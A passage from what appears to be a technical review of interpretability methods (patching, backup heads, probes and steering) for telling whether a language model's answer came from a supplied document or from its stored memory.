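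| Test | Either component is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one component in the clean run | answer stays, finds neither | answer changes, finds both |
| Restore one component in the corrupted run | answer returns, finds both | answer doesn't return, finds neither |

Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to sort a model's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts this combination of noising and denoising. If the two searches aren't about equally strict, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

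Denoising can also make a component look more independent than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored component carries whatever earlier components had passed to it. In the Ms Okello example, an early component might take "Uganda" from the staff memo and a later one might turn it into "Kampala". Restoring only the later component would bring back the answer, even though that component depended on the memo in the clean run.

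### Tracing a fact with and without a document

In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) used patching to measure how much a model relies on its memory when it has a document. For each of a set of simple facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, they had GPT-4 write a short context that contained the answer once. They then corrupted the prompt, restored MLP values one place at a time, and measured how much each restoration raised the probability of the answer. The mean of these increases is called the average indirect effect.

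For 50 facts in Llama-2-7B, the effect at the last token of the subject's name was 0.2 without a context and 0.0375 with one. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the model makes minimal use of its memory when it has a document.

The method gives this conclusion some support because it restored values. Restoring a memory that carried the answer should have brought the answer back, whereas a removal test would probably have missed a redundant memory.

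However, the model may still have recalled the answer from memory, with the test understating memory's role. The test corrupted only the subject's name when there was no context, but corrupted both the name and the whole context when there was one, so restoring one place left much more damage in the second case. Later heads might then have picked up noise from the context instead of the recalled answer. This could lower the measured effect even if memory contributed as much as before. Repeating the test with a context on an unrelated topic, corrupted in the same way, would show how much of the drop comes from the noise. The model may also have recalled the answer elsewhere, for instance at a mention of the subject in the context.

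The memory may instead have been a backup that would supply the answer if the page were deleted. If the memory were irrelevant, deleting the page would leave the model without an answer. Both possibilities are compatible with "minimal use" in the original run, and an effect of 0.0375 doesn't distinguish them.

Wadhwa and colleagues also blocked the end of the prompt from attending to particular words. Blocking the subject in the question lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%. Blocking the answer word in the context lowered it by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. These are removal tests, so the small effect of blocking the subject could mean that the model wasn't using memory or that the context compensated when memory was blocked. Blocking the answer word stopped the model from copying it directly, but most of the probability remained.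 Memory may have supplied that probability, or earlier layers may have already copied the answer to other words in the context. Blocking both routes in one run would show whether each had compensated for the loss of the other.

The attention measurements are less one-sided than the conclusion. In Phi-2, the contribution from the subject to the end of the prompt fell from 72.6 without a context to 10.7 with one, but in Llama-2 it fell only from 9.0 to 5.6, which is not minimal. The remaining contribution doesn't show that the model used its memory, though, since a model may also need the subject to find the right sentence in the context.

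Farahani and Johansson had a better starting point for finding where an answer came from, because they began with runs in which the document and memory agreed. They ran ATLAS on a page that gave Stockholm as Sweden's capital, replaced one component's values with those from a run in which the page gave Milan, and measured how far the odds moved from "Stockholm" to "Milan". A large shift means the answer in the original run was sensitive to what that component took from the page. But the copied values introduce a conflict that the original run didn't have, and sensitivity to the page doesn't rule out a contribution from memory.

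### Backup components

Researchers have found preemption inside language models, though not between a document and memory. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which the researchers call name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers knocked out all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. They called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

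Wang and colleagues suspected this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time. In the middle layers, where the repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less.

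Mueller classifies both results as preemption. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the component that acted or with the ones that would have compensated, and suggest that the theory of actual causality could help. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the component that acted is responsible, because we may hold the backup at its actual, inactive value. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because the backup usually compensates only partly, so removing the acting component still lowers the score somewhat, even if the answer stays the same.

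Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This reasonably describes what happens when components fail, but it could mislead someone looking for backups. Denoising copies values from the clean run, where a fully dormant backup has nothing useful to copy. Noising doesn't find it either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in tests that examine each component separately in the intact model.

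One method finds backup components by ablating each candidate twice, once with the acting components in place and once with them removed, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. On GPT-2 small, this separated the eight known backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers did similar damage, but the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular rather than a general response to disruption.

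Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment that matters more for provenance. When the backups were free to respond, removing the name movers changed the model's preference for "Mary" by only 0.28, from 2.57. They then removed the name movers while keeping the heads selected by their method frozen at their values from the undisturbed run, and the preference fell sharply. This frozen run has the same form as the Halpern–Pearl witness for the document, a run with neither the page nor recall, so such a run is feasible in practice.

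These studies don't show that memory acts as a backup for a document. The name movers and their backups all copy a name from the prompt. McGrath's prompts contained no document, so the model had to answer from memory. Gong's method also requires a researcher to supply the acting components, so a researcher applying it to the Kampala question would first have to find the heads that read the page.

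Self-repair may also have affected the results of Wadhwa's blocking experiments. If other components compensated when the end of the prompt lost access to the subject, the fall of less than 5% understates the subject's contribution. Such compensation can come from backup components, but removing a component can also change how the model rescales the remaining signals.

### Components that carry both kinds of knowledge

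The preemption models with separate variables for reading (DR) and recall (WR) assume that one can block recall without blocking reading. Some earlier work supported this by describing "context heads" and "memory heads". In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that many influential heads don't fit either description.

Li and colleagues tested a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on capital cities, using prompts with no false information, a single false sentence, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. Two of the four most influential "context heads" in the single-sentence test had the opposite effect in the paragraph test. For one of them, the same intervention raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. They attribute this to "superposition", in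 which a head contributes to both knowledge from the document and knowledge from memory, and its role depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

Interventions on several components could also work against each other. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Intervening on the best component raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it to only 0.14.

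This makes it risky to count pathways by counting heads. A head that researchers identify as recalling "Kampala" in a closed-book run may do something else when the page is in the prompt. If it carries both kinds of knowledge, blocking it also removes some of the model's ability to read the page. Researchers who report that both pathways acted may then have counted one component twice.

The two kinds of knowledge may still be separable at a finer level. A component's output is a long list of numbers, and different combinations of those numbers can carry different information. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents a method that divides a model's internal values into parts, called subspaces, that are as independent of each other as possible. In 2-billion-parameter models, Huang and Hahn report separate subspaces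 for knowledge from the context and from memory. This is compatible with Li's results, since one head could write to both subspaces. DR and WR might therefore correspond to subspaces rather than heads, in which case a researcher would have to patch the subspaces.

### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used patching to find out what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same structure. They copied internal values between the two runs and measured how strongly the model favored an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

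The decision depends heavily on matching names. In the Kampala prompt, an early MLP processes "Uganda" in the document, and its output affects the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the values at that one word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Corrupting one head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, whereas restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this pattern to an AND gate, in which several conditions must all hold.

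They expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's representation of the answer, but the values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences. The answer word still matters, since they also report that signals from earlier layers collect there and that a correct answer is necessary for the citation. But if the model cites the page mainly because the page and the question both mention Uganda, the citation would probably appear whether the model read "Kampala" or recalled it.

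Citing and answering seem to be partly separate. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of the citation components by 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with a negligible effect on the answers. On the harder HotpotQA questions, however, amplifying the same components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so some of them may help with answering too. The study covers one model and doesn't map the components that produce the answer. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that a citation shows where an answer came from, but doesn't show that any particular answer came from memory.

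### What would show that the document preempted memory

Suppose researchers have found the components that recall "Kampala" in a closed-book run, and those that read capitals from a page when the country is invented. They could then apply four tests to the open-book run about Uganda. Two use a neutral run, where the question is about an invented country and the page doesn't name its capital.

| Test | Overdetermination | Document preempts | Memory preempts |
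|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the recall components' open-book values into the neutral run | "Kampala" | not "Kampala" | "Kampala" |
| Copy the reading components' open-book values into the neutral run | "Kampala" | "Kampala" | not "Kampala" |
| Delete the page and freeze the recall components at their open-book values | "Kampala" stays | "Kampala" is lost | "Kampala" stays |
| Block recall and freeze the reading components at their open-book values | "Kampala" stays | "Kampala" stays | "Kampala" is lost |

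Each column is different, so these tests can distinguish structures that changes to the prompt cannot. They work because they use the values the components had when both sources were present. Blocking recall inside the model also approximates a run that no prompt can produce, in which the model has the document but not the memory.

To show that the document preempted memory, the results would have to match the middle column, and four further checks would have to succeed:

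- With the page deleted and the recall components left free, the model still answers "Kampala". Otherwise there was no backup.
- With an unrelated page of the same length, the recall components become active. Otherwise the longer prompt may have silenced them, whatever the page said.
- With recall blocked, the model can still read the capital of an invented country from a page. Otherwise the block has damaged reading as well.
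- With the page deleted and a similar set of unrelated components frozen instead, the answer survives. Otherwise freezing may do general damage.

The result also depends on where researchers intervene. The recall components might produce a full signal for "Kampala" that a later layer blocks because the page is in the prompt. The blocked signal is like Billy's rock, which is already in the air when Suzy's breaks the bottle. If researchers copied that signal into the neutral run, where nothing would block it, the model would answer "Kampala" and preemption would look like overdetermination. They would need to repeat the tests on later components, close to the final total, where little can still block a signal.

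Real results would probably be less clear-cut than the table. For example, the recall components might carry a third of their closed-book signal when the page is present, too little to produce the answer alone but enough to raise its score. Reporting how much each set of components contributed would then be more accurate than choosing one of the three columns.

Researchers could in principle run all of these tests on a single answer, because the model repeats the same calculation given the same prompt. An average over 50 facts, like Wadhwa's, can't show which source the model used for any one of them. None of the patching studies described here ran the full set of tests on a document that agreed with the model's memory.

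## Reading the source from the model's internal states

Patching tests need many runs for each answer, and researchers must first find which components get the answer from the document and which get it from memory. A probe would take much less work. It is a small classifier that predicts a property of a run from the model's internal values during that run, such as whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory. Once trained, it needs only the open-book run.

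The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of internal values at one word (the hidden state), **w** gives each value a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* on examples with known labels. The weights **w** define a direction, and hidden states further along it are more likely to get the label "memory".

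A probe's success is correlational evidence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may find features that the model doesn't use. A hidden state can also hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested models that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image showing the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

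Shih and colleagues found a similar gap when a language model had to choose between a text and its own memory. A direction learned from one set of facts distinguished confident from doubtful wording in another set almost perfectly. But swapping values along that direction at any single layer had almost no effect on which source the model followed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions.

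### Training on cases with one source

Brink and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved document or the model's memory, without using documents that contradict that memory. Their dataset, AttriWiki, contains prompts in which only one of the two sources should be able to supply the answer. They built it in four steps.

1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names from each passage.
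2. They tested whether the model under study could produce each name unaided. One test was a direct question. Another was a dialogue in which Alice has forgotten the name and Bob supplies it. The third was the passage itself, cut off just before the name first appeared.
3. If any test succeeded, GPT-4o-mini removed the name from the passage. Otherwise it removed a different name, so that signs of editing wouldn't give away the label.
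4. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and recorded the model's hidden states as it completed the sentence.

Brink and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 24,000 to 27,000 examples each. The main probe blends the hidden states of all layers, using weights it learns in training, then applies the formula above. They also tried a small neural network in place of the linear formula.

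The scores are macro-F1, which averages over the two classes and combines how many cases the probe finds with how many of its labels are right, with 1 being perfect. The main probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word or word-piece the model generated, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. The neural version's highest score was also 0.96.

To check for giveaways in the wording, they trained classifiers on the passages alone, which scored only 0.65 to 0.67. This rules out wording as a shortcut, but the probe might still be detecting whether the passage contains the name. In AttriWiki, the name appears in the passage in every "document" example and in no "memory" example, so checking for it would be enough to label nearly all the examples. The text classifiers couldn't do this because they never saw the answer. The probe might be able to, because the hidden state at the end of a name reflects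 both the prompt and the name the model has just produced.

The probe also worked on two existing question sets without further training. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, it was 92% to 99.6% accurate for facts the model couldn't produce without the paragraph. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it was 95.5% to 99.6% accurate. However, every SQuAD answer in this test had the label "document" and every WebQuestions answer had the label "memory", which makes these results less impressive.

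Two harder tests used altered versions of SQuAD. In one, the researchers paired facts the model knew with random paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't just detect that the prompt contains a passage. In the other, the paragraph contained the answer's exact words in an unrelated statement. For example, a question about Uganda's capital might come with a report of a football match in Kampala. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724, and the neural probe's fell to 0.541, which is close to chance.

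Brink and colleagues conclude that the neural probe had learned to detect repeated words and that the linear probe had learned something more robust. That seems right, though the linear probe still misclassified more than a quarter of the cases. A few of those may not be real errors, because the researchers didn't check that the paragraphs were irrelevant, and a stray mention of "Kampala" might help a model recall the answer.

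### Answers that both sources could supply

Brink and colleagues also ran the probe on questions that the model could answer from memory and that came with their original paragraphs, as in the Kampala case. The probe assigned 87.1% of the answers to the document.

They conclude from this that models "overwhelmingly default to the contextual channel" when either source could supply the answer, and that the probe doesn't merely detect whether the model has stored a fact. The second conclusion is sound, because a detector of stored facts would have classified nearly all of these answers as "memory".

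The first conclusion is much less secure. The probe's training data included no cases with two sources, and these test answers have no true labels, so the 87.1% only describes the probe's outputs and can't show whether they are correct.

The probe's two class probabilities also have to sum to 1. If the page and the memory both contributed to "Kampala", neither label is right. An output of 0.5 could mean either that both contributed or that the probe's classification was uncertain.

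Another possible explanation for all these results is that the probe detects whether something in the prompt supports the answer, rather than what caused the model to give it. Support and cause coincide in AttriWiki and in nearly every test of the probe, including one on prompts that contradict the model's memory.

| Test | Presumed source | Does the prompt support the answer? | Probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|
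| SQuAD paragraph, fact not recalled unaided | document | yes | "document" for 92% to 99.6% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | memory | no | "memory" for 95.5% to 99.6% |
| Known fact, random paragraph | memory | no | "memory" for 92% |
| Unrelated paragraph containing the answer's words | memory | no | accuracy of 0.724 |
| Paragraph contradicts memory | whichever source the answer matches | only if the answer matches the prompt | macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |
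| Either source is enough | unknown | yes | "document" for 87.1% |

In the first five rows, the source is the document exactly when the prompt supports the answer, so these tests can't show which of the two the probe detects. The two differ only in the last row. A model that always recalled "Kampala" and ignored the page could produce the same 87.1%, provided its hidden states encoded that the page gave the same answer. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this risk with probes that scored above chance on a property missing from the hidden states, because another feature correlated with it.

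One result suggests that the probe detects something about how the model handled an individual question. When known facts were paired with random paragraphs, answers that the probe assigned to the document were wrong more often, by up to about 70%. The model may have taken a wrong name from the paragraph in those cases. But then the prompt would also appear to support that name, so the result doesn't rule out the rival explanation.

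### Separate scores for memory and document

A probe could instead give each source its own score. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) do this in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* and prove that a single direction isn't enough. Let *c* be the document's contribution to a hidden state and *m* the memory's. A reading along one direction is a weighted sum, α = *s*·*c* + *t*·*m*, and infinitely many pairs of contributions give the same α. With *s* = −1 and *t* = 1, for example, the reading is 0 whether both contributions are 0.9 or both are 0.1.

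They ran three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with instructions to use only the supplied text, to ignore it, or to consider it, and then trained two perpendicular directions. Copying the component along the first direction from an "ignore" run should produce the remembered answer, and copying the component along the second from a "use only" run should produce the text's answer. A hidden state's score for each source is the size of its component along that source's direction.

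They report these scores for Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of text:

| Text supplied | Memory score | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| first 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| all of it | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With the full text, both scores are high, a result that Brink's probe cannot represent. This advantage disappears when Islam and colleagues analyze longer explanations, because they rescale the scores to add up to 1. Scores of 0.85 and 0.87 then become 0.49 and 0.51, as would scores a fifth as large.

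For supportive cases, in which the text repeats what the model knows, they conclude that the final answer aligns more with the memory direction. This is the opposite of AttriWiki's 87.1%. They base their conclusion largely on comparing two datasets that contain mostly conflicts with two that rely more on common sense. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and commonsense questions may simply prompt more recall than SQuAD's factual ones. The two scores are also hard to compare directly, since the document score is 0.24 even when there is no document.

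Islam and colleagues give no separate preference for the final answer in complementary cases, where the model needs both sources. They describe high scores on both directions as consistent with both supportive and complementary cases, so two high scores don't show whether the model needed both sources or could have answered from either one.

A high score also doesn't establish that the model used the source. Llama's memory score was almost the same with the full text as with no text. That could mean that the model was still recalling the answer, or only that its hidden states still reflected a stored fact without the model using it.

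Islam and colleagues tested their directions by intervention. When they set the two scores by hand and left out the special instructions, the models gave the matching instruction's answer 83% to 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions can influence which source a model follows. It isn't evidence about supportive cases, though, because all three instructions lead to the same answer there, so the model would pass the test whatever the directions did.

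### Output probabilities with the document present

Abbas and colleagues looked for a claim's source in the model's output instead of its hidden states. With the passages in the prompt, they measured the probability of the disputed number and the entropy at that position, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On the five larger models, these measurements separated their two kinds of claim with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, and every confidence interval included 0.5, which is chance. Without the passages, the same measurements scored between 0.67 and 0.83.

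Their explanation is that a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the fact. The model could give "Kampala" a probability of 0.97 whether it copied the word from the passage or recalled it from memory.

From this they argue that a detector which reads the model's state while it is answering is "reading the wrong quantity". Taken literally, that claim would also rule out Brink's probe. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim in their limitations section, where they say that they tested only output probabilities and that hidden states could carry information those probabilities lack. A model reduces thousands of hidden-state values to one probability for "Kampala", so two runs can reach the same probability through quite different calculations.

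The two studies also set tasks of different difficulty. Brink's probe scored above 0.9 on prompts with only one source. Abbas and colleagues derived their labels from contradictory passages. They started with answers that were in the original passages and that the model could often produce from memory as well.

Running Brink's probe on those original answers would test whether it detects more than support. Every passage contains the disputed number, so a probe that detected only support would assign nearly all the answers to the document and separate the two kinds of claim no better than chance. Even if Brink's probe did better, the labels would describe how the model handled a later conflict.

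### Steering along the probe's direction

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) looks for internal differences between texts a model trained on and texts it didn't. The requirements it gives for what would count as verified attribution include examples designed to force the model to use a known source, and interventions on the internal values that seem to carry the information. AttriWiki provides such examples but not the interventions.

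*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the second. The researchers gave models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The models answered "Paris" whether the document named Paris as the capital or was about Canada. When asked afterwards for the source, they replied "context" for the Paris document and "knowledge" for the Canada one. With the Paris document, either source was enough to produce the answer, so the reply "context" may be wrong. The study doesn't test whether it is, because the researchers kept only runs with the expected reply.

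They did establish how the models produced the reply. Deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the reply. Copying the stored internal values for the question and answer from one run into the other changed it every time, although the question and answer were worded identically in both runs. The models were therefore relying on a trace left from answering, not rereading the document.

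The researchers then averaged the difference between the stored values in the two kinds of run and used the result as a direction. In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, shifting the values along this direction reversed 98.9% to 100% of the replies. The researchers also applied the shift while the models were answering questions with a false document, such as one that named Tokyo. It switched 51% to 71% of the answers from the document's to the remembered one, and 73% to 85% from the remembered one to the document's, against the prompt's instructions in both cases. Random shifts of the same size switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in one condition where they switched 24%.

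So a direction fitted on answers that agree can help decide between sources that disagree. Afendulev and colleagues caution against reading too much into what the direction represents, because their contrast "does not separate evidence availability from source use". The two sets of runs differed in whether a supporting document was available.

When the document and the model's memory agree, steering alone can't test whether a probe reads a cause of the answer, because the model would answer "Kampala" from either source. The test also has to remove a source. Brink's probe reads the hidden state after the model has begun its answer, so the steering would have to start earlier, while the model processes the question.

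| Run | If the direction controls the source | If it only registers the source |
|---|---|---|
| Page about Uganda present, steer either way | "Kampala" | "Kampala" |
| Page deleted, steer towards "document" | the model often loses "Kampala" | "Kampala" |
| Page about an invented country, steer towards "memory" | the model often fails to read the capital | the model reads the capital |

Steering with random vectors of the same size should leave the answers intact, and so should steering towards the one source that remains. Otherwise the steering may just be damaging the model.

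If the direction passed, researchers could apply a version of the earlier freezing test to the original answer. They would delete the page but hold the hidden state's position along the direction at its open-book value. If the model then stopped answering "Kampala", that would suggest the document had preempted the memory, provided the model still answered "Kampala" when the position was held at a value from a run with an unrelated page.

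If steering failed to change the answer, the result would be harder to interpret, because a probe's direction can mix features that affect the output with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output far more often than ablating features that only the probe relied on. Shih and colleagues had a much larger effect when they swapped values at eight layers than at one, so a failure at a single layer would not show that the probe's direction has no effect on the output.
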